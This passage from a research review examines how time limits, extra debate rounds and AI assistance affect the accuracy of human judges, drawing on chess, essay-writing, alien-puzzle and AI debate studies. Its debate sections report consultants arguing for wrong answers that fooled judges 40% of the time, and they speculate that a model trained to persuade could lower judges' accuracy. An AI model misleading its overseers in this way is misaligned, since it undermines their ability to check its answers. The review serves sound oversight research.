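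The evidence-accumulation model behaves the same way. Suppose the noise s is 1 and the drift rate (the strength of the evidence) is 1.5 per minute on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. The earlier formulas then give these figures for two values of the boundary a, the amount of evidence a judge needs before answering.

| Evidence demanded | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 95% right, 36 seconds on average | 73% right, 55 seconds on average |
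| a = 1.5 | 99% right, 59 seconds on average | 82% right, 114 seconds on average |

A more careful judge takes longer and does better on both easy and hard questions. Yet at either level of care, the slower answers are less accurate, because more of them are to hard questions. If every question had the same drift rate, quick and slow answers would be equally accurate in this simple model.

### Slow errors in psychology

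Psychologists call accuracy plotted against time taken a conditional accuracy function. They usually sort a person's answers from fastest to slowest, divide them into groups and work out the share correct in each. Van Maanen, Katsimpokis and van Campen (2018) describe several common patterns in *Fast and slow errors*. Errors cluster among the fast answers when something tempts people into a response, and among the slow ones when people feel time running out. Van Maanen and colleagues object to averaging within groups and instead fit a smooth curve by logistic regression, but their curve still describes the time people chose to take.

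Accuracy plotted against time taken can rise and then fall. *Decisions are expedited through multiple neural adjustments spanning the sensorimotor hierarchy* reports that accuracy in quick visual decisions declined over the slower responses, and links the decline to growing urgency. A person who feels urgency settles for weaker evidence as time passes, so the slowest answers are the least well supported. The decline does not show that a longer deadline would have lowered accuracy.

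In *Spontaneous and imposed speed of cognitive test responses*, De Boeck, Chen and Davison (2017) gave the same test with and without a time limit on each question. The limits lowered accuracy, but within each version faster answers tended to be more accurate, to a degree that varied from question to question. They suggest that people's mental capacity varies during a test, and that people are both quicker and more accurate when it is higher. If so, sorting the questions by difficulty would not be enough to isolate the effect of time.

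Outside the laboratory, taking more time can go with either higher or lower accuracy. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, found that small changes in people's speed had no consistent relationship with their accuracy.

### Tournament chess

Chess is useful for testing whether this pattern extends to decisions that take minutes, because a clock records the time taken for each move and a chess program far stronger than any human player can identify the best move.

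Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, studied more than 215,000 moves by professional players, leaving out each player's first 15 moves because players often know these by heart. They compared moves by the same player in the same game. In games with at least two hours per player, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the program's best move. In an earlier version of the study, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022), players spent an average of 2.7 minutes per move and played the best move 56.5% of the time. For moves that took two minutes longer than average, that share would be about 52%.

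The decline was steady from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest, so a few obvious quick moves can't explain it. It also appeared in games with only three to ten minutes per player.

Sunde and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of difficulty by adjusting for how many positions the program had to examine, how far the best move stood above the second best, and how much time the player had left. The drop per minute shrank only from 2.3 points to 1.8, and it remained when they used other measures of difficulty, including some from a program trained to imitate human players. They suggest that longer thought reflects difficulty as the player experiences it, which none of these measures fully captures. Researchers who study judges have much cruder measures, such as QuALITY's division into HARD and EASY questions, so statistical adjustment is even less likely to remove the effect in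 their data.

Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, give good evidence against the general explanation that long thought makes players worse. They compared 20 grandmasters' play in slow tournaments, which allowed an average of three minutes per move, and fast ones, which allowed 7.5 seconds. The tournaments were held in the same Dutch town in 1998 and 1999. The analysis covered 104 pairs of games, so each player faced the same opponents at both speeds. Players chose a worse move than a chess program's choice 20% of the time in the slow games and 27% in the fast ones. Their average mistake was also larger in the fast games, at about one and a half pawns' worth of advantage compared with about one in the slow games.

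Vidulich and Tsang also looked at time taken within slow games, using 11 world championship matches. Moves that took under a minute generally had a lower expected loss than slower ones, but the fast moves made just before move 40 were much worse. Players had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves, so many were short of time by then. A player's choice to move quickly suggests that the position is easy, so the effect of time pressure has to be judged from fast moves that the clock forced.

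They also found that slower decisions were more often mistakes, but the mistakes were smaller. A study that scores each answer only as right or wrong would miss the reduction in size.

The chess clock also understates thinking time, because players think during their opponent's turn. QuALITY's speed check has the same flaw, since workers could think about the question before the timer started.

Studying a single position also holds difficulty constant. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compared players' moves in two common online chess positions, across games ranging from one minute per player to 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. In one position, the move that looked best at first glance was also the best after deep search, and the time allowed made no difference. In the other, deep search found a better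 move, and players chose better moves in longer games, up to a plateau, with weaker players gaining most.

This is close to an accuracy–time curve, and its shape depended on whether the position rewarded thought. However, players choose which length of game to play. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) report in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* that players think longer when thinking is worth more, and that stronger players do this more. Skill therefore affects how players use time as well as how well they play.

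### Limits that judges do not reach

A judge who would stop after 50 seconds behaves much the same under a 90-second limit as under a 120-second one, so a longer limit can help only judges who would have run out of time.

Suppose one judge in ten would use more than 90 seconds, and raising the limit to 120 seconds increases those judges' accuracy by 15 points. Average accuracy rises by 1.5 points, say from 67% to 68.5%. Detecting that difference takes about 15,000 judgments at each limit. If every judge needed the extra time and gained 15 points, about 130 judgments at each limit would be enough.

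When no judge reaches either time limit, accuracy under the two limits will be the same apart from chance, whatever effect longer thought would have had. A manager can conclude from this flat line that a longer limit alone will not help. Getting judges to use the extra time still might, because none of them has tried it, so the line doesn't show a ceiling on accuracy.

In the single-turn debate study, at least half of the judges who had only the story finished with at least 20 seconds left, so a 120-second limit could have made little difference to them.

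### Putting the experimenter in control of time

The simplest fix is to assign each judgment a random time budget, for example one, three, ten or 30 minutes. Hard questions and weak judges are then spread evenly across the budgets, apart from chance. Researchers need to compare judgments by assigned budget, because grouping them by time taken would again mix the effect of time with differences in question difficulty and judge skill.

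Researchers can still estimate how much the extra time improved accuracy if the limit affects accuracy only by changing how long judges take. They divide the difference in accuracy by the difference in average time taken. In the example above, one judge in ten took 30 seconds longer, so average time rose by three seconds and accuracy by 1.5 points. That is half a point per second, or 15 points for 30 seconds, which is the true gain. The estimate applies only to judges whose time the longer limit changed.

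A time limit may change how a judge works as well as when they stop. A judge who knows that time is short may search for keywords instead of reading, or may panic. Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen (2020), in *Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect*, found that telling people to be quick produced a different speed–accuracy curve from giving them a deadline, so the kind of time pressure matters too.

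Short limits also leave some questions unanswered. *Between-subjects speed-accuracy trade-off for a random dot motion task* describes an experiment with 400 people in eleven groups, most with average deadlines between 0.2 and 2.5 seconds. Accuracy on attempted trials rose with the deadline, and the team counted missed trials separately. If judges answer 70% of two-option questions in time and get 80% of those right, their accuracy is 80% on the questions they attempted, 56% if blanks count as wrong, and 71% if the experimenter fills the blanks with random guesses. Because blanks are most common at short limits, the way they are scored can change the shape of the curve.

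Performance can also stay flat across randomly assigned time limits even when people use the extra time. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment on a simpler board game, four in a row, in which players had different time limits per move. With more time, players planned further ahead but did not play better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

A forced minimum time prevents judges from stopping early. The experimenter locks the answer button until, say, ten minutes have passed. If the maximum is just above the minimum, every judge spends nearly the same time, much as in the response-signal experiments. The lock keeps judges present but does not ensure that they keep working. Someone who made up their mind after two minutes may spend the other eight looking at their phone, and the resulting flat curve would reflect boredom. Adding questions whose answers appear late in the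 text would help show whether judges kept reading. Waiting can also annoy judges enough to make them careless on later questions, and the experimenter has to pay for every idle minute.

The third option is to ask for an answer at set moments, such as after one, three and ten minutes, while the judge keeps working on the same question. Each question then serves as its own comparison, so far fewer judgments are needed. Suppose that between two moments 10% of judgments change from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong, a net gain of three percentage points. About 1,500 judgments, each recorded at both moments, would usually be enough to detect this gain, compared with about 3,400 separate judgments at each of two time limits.

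However, asking judges for an early answer may change their later ones if they stick to their first answer, as judges in the two-turn debate study may have done. The interruption could also improve later answers by making judges notice what they don't know. An experimenter can check for either effect by having some judges answer only once, at ten minutes, and comparing their accuracy with that of the other judges' final answers.

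The closest evidence from chess suggests that people do revise. Vidulich and Tsang summarise an experiment by Moxley and colleagues in which players had five minutes to find the best move while thinking aloud. Their final moves were better than the first moves they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. They kept the first move only 45% of the time overall, and stronger players kept it 22% of the time in difficult positions. The first move mentioned isn't quite a first answer, though, since a player may mention a move without meaning to play it.

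### When slower judges are no more accurate

Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between judges' accuracy and their average time, but this compares different people, so differences in skill can hide the benefit of time. Suppose 30 more seconds would raise any judge's accuracy by five points. One judge takes 60 seconds and is 67% accurate. Another is five points less accurate at any given time but takes 90 seconds, and so is also 67% accurate. Comparing these two judges shows no relationship between time and accuracy, although both would be more accurate with a longer limit if they used the extra time.

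A correlation of zero across 194 judges is also compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.14 in either direction. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs*, a meta-analysis, found that even in simple laboratory tasks, the people who slow down most on the harder version of a task are often not the ones who make the most extra errors.

AI help gives judges another reason to stop early or late, because they can quickly accept an answer that looks convincing and investigate one that doesn't. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions. The judge quickly accepts 70 of its correct answers and ten of its wrong ones, so 87.5% of the quick judgments are right. The judge spends five minutes on each of the other 20 questions and gets 14 of them right, or 70%. These slow judgments are less accurate than the quick ones, but the assistant was right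 on only ten of those 20 questions, so the extra time raised the judge's overall accuracy from 80% to 84%.

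## Whether it matters when the AI's help arrives

AI help leads judges to stop early on some questions and spend longer on others, so it may change how much accuracy they gain from extra time. To measure that, an experimenter has to vary both the help and the time. This takes at least four groups, one for each combination of help or no help and a short or long time limit. In the two experiments closest to this design, people gained less from extra time when they had AI help, but their main scores did not fall with more time.

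### Ten minutes or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as members of a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to write an essay explaining whether the council should accept, using seven documents that included a brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

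Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average. Under each limit, one group could use a chatbot throughout, one only in the first third of the time, one only in the last third, and one not at all. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had all seven documents. Everyone stayed on the task until time ran out, so the experimenters controlled the time taken as well as the time allowed, although some people may have finished early and waited.

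Essays earned a point for each valid argument from a fixed list, each reference to a document and each judgment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each fabrication, repetition or writing error. A language model graded the essays. A researcher scored 100 of them by hand and agreed with the model 94.7% of the time on whether a given argument was present. After the essay, participants summarised the documents from memory, rated each one as trustworthy, mixed or untrustworthy, and judged eight factual statements as right or wrong.

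In the table, each cell gives the average score with 10 minutes and then with 30.

| Measure | Chatbot in first third | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot in last third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score | 3.80 → 4.51 | 3.49 → 4.71 | 1.86 → 5.77 | 2.75 → 5.76 |
| Documents recalled, out of seven | 1.96 → 2.23 | 1.85 → 2.03 | 1.94 → 2.56 | 2.11 → 2.99 |
| Trustworthiness ratings correct | 28.5% → 37.7% | 28.3% → 34.0% | 35.6% → 39.0% | 35.3% → 44.3% |
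| Statements judged correctly | 51.1% → 54.6% | 50.3% → 59.4% | 52.7% → 55.4% | 50.0% → 57.9% |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given ten minutes and the worst when given thirty. Zhi and colleagues call this a temporal reversal, but only the ranking of the groups reversed, as every group scored higher with more time. The extra 20 minutes added 3.01 points for people without the chatbot and 1.22 points, about 60% less, for people who had it throughout.

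The evidence that the gain from extra time depends on access to the chatbot is fairly strong (p < 0.001 for the overall interaction). The evidence that the chatbot harmed people who had plenty of time is weaker. At 30 minutes, people without it scored 1.05 points higher than people who had it throughout, but the standard error was about 0.58, and no difference between groups at that limit was statistically significant. At 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than people who got it late, but not significantly better than people who never had it.

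Part of the interaction also comes from the late group finishing almost a point lower than the group without a chatbot, which is odd because both worked under the same conditions for the first six minutes and 40 seconds of the ten-minute task. This may be chance, or the arrival of the chatbot may have distracted people who were trying to finish. In the late group, 38% reported little or no use of it. If we compare only continuous access with no access, the gains from time differ by 1.79 points (standard error about 0.82), which is just significant before any correction for multiple comparisons.

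If both these groups' scores rose in a straight line, they would cross at about 18 minutes. But with only two time limits, the crossing could be almost anywhere between 10 and 30 minutes.

### The ratings of sources

Judging how far to trust a source is similar to judging an AI's evidence. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout rated 34.0% of the documents correctly, compared with 44.3% for people without it, a significant difference. Both groups did better with more time, but people with the chatbot gained 5.7 percentage points and people without it gained 9.0, so those with the chatbot lost at most part of the benefit of extra time.

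Even that is uncertain, because the two gains differ by 3.3 points with a standard error of about 5.3, and seven points of the gap already existed at ten minutes. The simplest interpretation is that continuous access made people worse at rating sources under both limits. All the groups did poorly, given that choosing among the three ratings at random would give 33% correct. However, participants could also say that they didn't know or hadn't read the document, and those answers counted as wrong.

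The chatbot's effect on recall was clearer at 30 minutes, when people who had it throughout remembered about one fewer document than people without it. But Zhi and colleagues report no significant interaction between time and access for recall, the ratings or the factual statements.

Late access had one advantage, which was less one-sided essays. People who wrote without a chatbot became more one-sided as they had more time. The numbers of arguments for and against the offer in their essays differed by an average of 2.49 at ten minutes and 4.41 at 30 minutes. The late group's 30-minute essays had about as many arguments in total, but the average difference was 3.42. Fifteen of the group's 48 members made their essays more balanced after the chatbot became available, including eight who had previously given only arguments against the offer. Late help might similarly benefit a judge who has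 already settled on an answer.

### Where the extra twenty minutes went

People with continuous access got more valid arguments from the chatbot when they had more time, an average of 3.52 each in the ten-minute task and 6.73 in the thirty-minute task. The number in their essays grew much less, from 3.26 to 4.42, and almost all of the growth was in arguments the chatbot had also made. The number of arguments that were not in its replies rose by 0.07, while the number of arguments rose by 2.10 among people without a chatbot.

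People with continuous access also went back to fewer documents while writing the thirty-minute essay, opening 2.42 different ones on average, compared with 3.63 for people without the chatbot.

They may have spent their spare time reading the chatbot's replies, but that can't explain the results of the group that had the chatbot only at the start. In the thirty-minute task, that group had 20 minutes to work after it lost access, as long as the late group had before gaining it. Yet its number of arguments not found in the chatbot's replies rose by only 0.28 compared with the ten-minute task, while the late group's rose by 1.80. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's first replies anchored people, shaping which documents and ideas they pursued.

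### The AI's answer before or after the person's own

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), participants played doctors who chose among several medicines for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The best medicine earned full marks and a less effective one earned half. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so a person who always copied it would score 70%.

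In the main experiment, 316 people each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. One group saw no AI recommendation. A second saw the recommendation and a short explanation along with each puzzle. A third saw them only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A fourth got a random mix of these three arrangements. Half the participants also saw two clocks, one counting down the 20 minutes and one counting down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers only turned red and went negative, so the clocks created pressure without limiting the time spent on each puzzle.

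The table gives each result with the clocks and then without them. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people also chose.

| Help | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% → 66% | 44 → 86 | – |
| AI's answer first | 74% → 77% | 41 → 76 | 59% → 41% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 76% → 79% | 55 → 79 | 44% → 36% |
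| Random mix | 73% → 73% | 54 → 76 | 44% → 50% |

Without the clocks, unaided people took about twice as long and were 15 points more accurate. People who saw the AI's answer first also took almost twice as long, but they were only three points more accurate. The AI's help therefore raised accuracy by 23 points with the clocks and by 11 points without them. This agrees with the essay experiment, but the unaided groups were small, and the 12-point difference between the two gains has a standard error of about seven points.

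Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than people who answered before seeing it, and they followed significantly more of its bad recommendations. The two groups were about equally accurate. Without time pressure, the order made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or overreliance.

Overreliance can rise by 18 points while accuracy falls by only three because the AI's recommendation was wrong or second-best on 40% of puzzles, so the rise affects about seven puzzles in every 100. Swaroop and colleagues note that second-best recommendations are easy to check and do treat the alien. If people mostly followed those, they would lose at most half a mark each time, which would lower accuracy by at most 3.6 points in total. The same overreliance would lower accuracy more if the AI were wrong more often or its mistakes lost more marks.

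People who followed more of the AI's bad recommendations in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten as well. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by their early behaviour. The group that had relied less on the AI went on to do better than both unaided people and the AI alone in nearly every condition, while the other group did not. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the group that had relied more on the AI was right 55% of the time when they saw its answer first and 70% when they had to answer first. These results come from an exploratory analysis of the people who got the mix, so the groups are small.

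Moving the same judges from short time limits to long ones can hide an effect that separate groups would show. In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Once they had worked with the clocks, they kept working fast after the clocks disappeared. Overreliance on an AI answer shown first was 56% with the clocks and 51% without them, but the difference was not significant.

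### Leaning on the AI under pressure

There are two rival explanations for why AI help changes the value of extra time. The first is that people in a hurry rely on the AI because they have no time to question it. If so, more time should let them catch more of its mistakes and recover some accuracy on the questions it gets wrong.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give this account a mathematical form. A judge choosing between two answers starts with some prior odds, then multiplies them by the odds that the evidence suggests and the odds that the AI's answer suggests. Biases appear as exponents:

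final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

An unbiased judge has all three exponents equal to 1, and a judge who is anchored on the AI's answer has β above 1. If the prior odds are even, the evidence favours answer A by 6 to 1 and the AI's answer favours B by 4 to 1, an unbiased judge picks A, at odds of 1.5 to 1. With β = 1.5, the AI's answer counts as 8 to 1, and the judge picks B.

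β should fall with time because people start from the answer in front of them and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, so they stop once their answer seems plausible, and they stop sooner when they are short of time. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with Mechanical Turk workers who saw the AI's prediction before making their own decision. Workers with more time agreed with the AI less often on trials designed to reveal anchoring.

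Agreeing less with the AI is useful only when the AI is wrong. In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time on cases where the AI had low confidence and less on the others. People disagreed with the AI more often when its confidence was low and its answer was wrong, particularly when they saw an explanation based on its confidence. But their overall accuracy was about the same as under other ways of dividing the time.

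The rise in overreliance from 41% to 59% in the alien puzzles supports the same account. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) also gives it weak support. In this pathology study, people estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with AI advice. Their average reliance on the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. These are simple averages over 280 estimates each, with no test of the difference.

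Other results point the opposite way. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023) had people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and varied the time for each stage separately. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the study found that less time to study the problem did not consistently make people rely on the AI more, and less time to revise the first answer usually made them rely on it less.

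Both findings make sense if people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have. People who see the AI's answer first would then keep it, and people who answer first wouldn't have time to be persuaded by the AI. But in the alien puzzles, overreliance also rose slightly under time pressure when people answered first, which this explanation doesn't predict.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found a more general decline in judgment. They asked 302 people whether short hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews. In some rounds, a correct answer earned a bonus only if it came within 30 seconds. When the advice came with a written explanation, people under this pressure were significantly less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one,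 and significantly less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Haduong and Smith think the pressure made people rely more on the AI, but that would explain only why people gave up correct answers, since greater reliance would also have led them to accept more of the AI's good advice.

Participants in the timed rounds rushed, using only 20 seconds on average even though they had time left. In other rounds, where they lost money for wrong answers, people spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

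### Reading the AI instead of the source

On the other account, people with AI help spend extra time on its output, while people without help spend it on the source. Extra time therefore helps assisted people less, whether or not the AI makes mistakes. The essay experiment is the best evidence for this account, because people with continuous access got more of their arguments from the chatbot and opened fewer documents.

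*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from a task without time limits. The researchers gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from a language model that was wrong half the time. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw a measure of the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

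People who saw the uncertainty of each reasoning step checked less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw only the answer. The paper reports inconsistent click rates for this group, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took, which suggests that people who checked less spent some of the saved time studying the display, although nobody measured this directly. One participant explained that the AI tool had summarised all the key information.

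They checked less but were about as accurate, answering 64.6% of questions correctly compared with 65.7% for people who saw only the answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. People who saw the uncertainty of each word agreed with the model more often (73.0% compared with 67.4%), including on questions it got wrong. On such hard questions, spending more time on sources may not help much, because people who find the right page may not understand it well enough to correct the AI. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got half of the questions right.

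The two accounts lead to different predictions about the questions an AI gets wrong. If people rely on the AI because they are short of time, a longer limit should raise their accuracy on those questions. If they spend the extra time on its output, accuracy should rise much less, and a model trained to persuade might even lower it. The alien puzzle results fit the first prediction, since people without the clocks followed fewer bad recommendations, but they still followed 41% when they saw the AI's answer first. The essay experiment can't test either prediction, because Zhi and colleagues found no case in their trials where the chatbot misrepresented a document.

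### How close these tasks come to judging an answer about a text

A judge of QuALITY questions has a text too long to read in the time allowed, one correct answer to find, and help that may be wrong. None of these experiments combines all three features with different time limits. The essay task has documents to search but no correct answer, and its main score counts arguments, which increase with writing time. The alien puzzles have a best answer and an unreliable AI, but the whole problem fits on one screen, so people spend their time reasoning rather than searching. The hotel reviews are at most 120 words and contain little evidence of the right answer. People usually judge them correctly only about 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. The medical questions come closest, with right answers, sources to check and a model that is often wrong, but they had no time limit.

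The eight factual statements are the part of the essay experiment most like a QuALITY question. On these, the extra 20 minutes raised accuracy by 9.1 points for people who had the chatbot throughout and by 7.9 points for people without it, so the chatbot did not seem to reduce the gain from time. But the standard error of the difference between those gains is nearly five points, which means the results are also consistent with continuous access cancelling almost the whole gain.

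## Whether more rounds of argument work like more time

A judge who has the text can use extra time to read more of it, but one who sees only what the debaters choose to show has less use for extra time unless it includes another round of argument, in which each debater speaks once more. In the timed debates from 2022, judges could search the story. The studies in this section either hid the story from judges or used claims with no source text, and they measured length mainly in rounds.

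### Judges who choose when to stop

Michael and colleagues ran debates with no time limit in which the judge could not see the story. They used HARD questions from QuALITY that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Each speech could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so both debaters' quotations in a round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, could question the debaters, and either stopped or asked for another round.

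The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. A consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so rounds in both formats had the same maximum length. Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them from its debate team, took turns as debaters, consultants and judges. In other sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant.

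The last two columns of the table multiply the average amount per round by the average number of rounds, so they are approximate.

| Set-up | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Text per session | New quotation per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 3,600 characters | 980 characters |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 4,000 characters | 1,600 characters |
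| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 4,500 characters | 480 characters |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 3,900 characters | 710 characters |

Judges of human debates were ten points more accurate than judges of human consultancies and needed fewer rounds. The difference in accuracy is only just significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for who was judging). The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because the team began consultancies in June 2023, four months after the debates, and some of the participants had changed by then.

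Michael and colleagues describe the debates as 68% of the length of the consultancies, counting by rounds. Debaters wrote more per round than consultants, so the debates were about 89% as long in characters. Either kind of session contains 600 to 700 words from the debaters or consultant, which takes less than three minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The judge's total time is harder to determine because participants could take their turns whenever they liked. In one published debate, the judge apologises for a comment made the previous week.

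Extra rounds also vary in how much new information they give the judge. AI debates ran for about one round more than human debates but gave the judge half as much new quoted text. In debates, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted was a repeat, compared with 3% for human debaters. Another round from a debater that repeats itself this much shows the judge little more of the story.

### Why judges stopped too early

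Judges tried to maximise their average score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked to continue. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure expects a score of −0.47. If another round would raise that confidence to 92%, the expected score becomes −0.40, or −0.45 after the penalty for continuing, so the extra round is worthwhile.

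Judges often stopped early. In 25% of the debates they got wrong (about six of roughly two dozen), they had decided after a single round. In another 8% (about two debates), they had stopped as soon as they changed their minds, before either debater could answer their new reasoning. To know whether stopping early caused the errors, we would also need to know how many correct judgments came after one round, since judges also stop early on easy questions. Comparing long sessions with short ones has the same problem, because judges chose the length. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges stopped early because judging another round took effort, which the scoring ignored.

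Judges can also spend a long time in consultancies and gain very little. The average score in human consultancies was −1.24, while a judge who said 50–50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The penalty for four rounds is at most 0.2, so the average would be no better than 50–50 even without it. Judges scored this low despite being right 74% of the time because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge loses 0.07 points for giving 95% to the right answer and 4.3 for giving 95% to the wrong one.

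Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. More rounds gave these judges more chances to ask, but the person answering had no reason to help. Judges found some ways around this, such as asking for quotations from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned.

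### Three rounds for everyone

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fixed every debate at three rounds instead of letting judges choose when to stop, partly because Michael's team had found that judges stopped early. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each speech, the model wrote 16 drafts, and the software used the one that another copy rated most persuasive. Each transcript could have at most 900 words. The 21 judges, selected from 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their answers well, never saw the story. They answered 47 hard QuALITY questions with two options each.

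Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. In a separate test with different questions, people who saw only a question and its two answers were right 60% of the time.

Some judges read a finished transcript, while others could comment or ask questions after each round, then waited 30 to 60 seconds for the debaters' next speeches. Accuracy was identical in the two kinds of debate, which surprised Khan and colleagues because judges who can ask questions can steer the debate towards what they are unsure about. If the 953 judgments were evenly split among the two kinds of debate and two kinds of consultancy, there were about 240 of each. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of debate would then be about three points, so a real gain of five points from asking questions could have gone undetected.

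The team reports more than a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgments, including training and earlier trials. If all those hours went on these judgments, each took a little over nine minutes on average. That includes waiting for speeches and writing an explanation of every answer, but it is more than twice as long as it takes to read 900 words. The judges earned $35 an hour, so their pay gave them no reason to hurry.

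### Which mistakes more time could fix

Khan's team read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgments and recorded the causes of each, often more than one. In 67% of the wrong debate judgments, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In 25% the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence, and in 9% the debate was confusing even for an attentive reader.

More time with the same transcript could help judges who were inattentive or confused, but it can't give them a quotation that no debater offered. Khan's judges got 12% of debates wrong. Perfect attention would have added at most three points of accuracy, and perfectly clear debates about one more. In the human debates run by Michael's team, judges had missed a clear argument in 38% of their mistakes, so catching those arguments could have added about six points. Michael's judges already had no time limit, and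 Khan's had about nine minutes, so a longer limit probably wouldn't add even this much.

Another round could help with the poor quotations if the debater finds better ones. Khan's team tested the effect of extra rounds only with AI judges, in debates of one to six rounds on 400 questions. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate. These results are the closest thing to a measured accuracy curve for rounds of debate.

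In consultancy, by contrast, the AI judges became more accurate with more rounds. Khan and colleagues think an AI judge that asks more questions becomes less likely to go along with the consultant. In a debate, the opponent already does some of that questioning in the second round, which may be why later rounds add little accuracy.

People may behave differently from these models, which were less accurate judges than people in every set-up. In a survey, seven of 16 human judges said more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first. But most also said they relied mainly on quotations, which were the debaters' weakest point.

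In one of the earlier trials with people, the team varied the length of speeches instead of the number of rounds. Some debaters wrote 80 to 110 words per speech and others 300 to 350, so judges of the longer debates had about three times as much to read. Accuracy on finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92% across all the trials, including that one. Each trial covered only 16 to 47 questions, so these results rule out a large effect of length but not a small one.

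### More judges, or more discussion

Extra human time can also go to more judges. When Khan's team combined the confidence-weighted votes of up to six judges, accuracy after a debate rose from 88% to 95–98%. This takes up to six times as much human time per question, but no single judge given six times as long has shown a comparable gain.

The software generated a new debate for every judge, so the combined votes of six judges on one question drew on six different debates. A passage that the honest debater missed in one debate could turn up in another. Khan and colleagues do not know how much of the gain comes from correcting judges' mistakes and how much from correcting debaters' mistakes. If it comes mostly from correcting debaters' mistakes, one judge who read six separate debates might do nearly as well as six judges.

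Carro and colleagues tested the effect of giving judges more time together but no new argument. Across their five experiments, 507 people each judged one scientific or technical claim. The debaters, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each had three turns of at most 100 words, so a full debate takes about two and a half minutes to read.

In one experiment, small groups read a debate, answered separately, then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion. The discussion took longer than the reading but did not improve accuracy. In another experiment, people discussed the debate with two AI models instead, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

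Fixing the number of turns also makes Carro's comparison between debate and consultancy cleaner than Michael's. The share of people who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among those who questioned a consultant. These percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, so 15 more people were right after the debate and two fewer after the consultancy.

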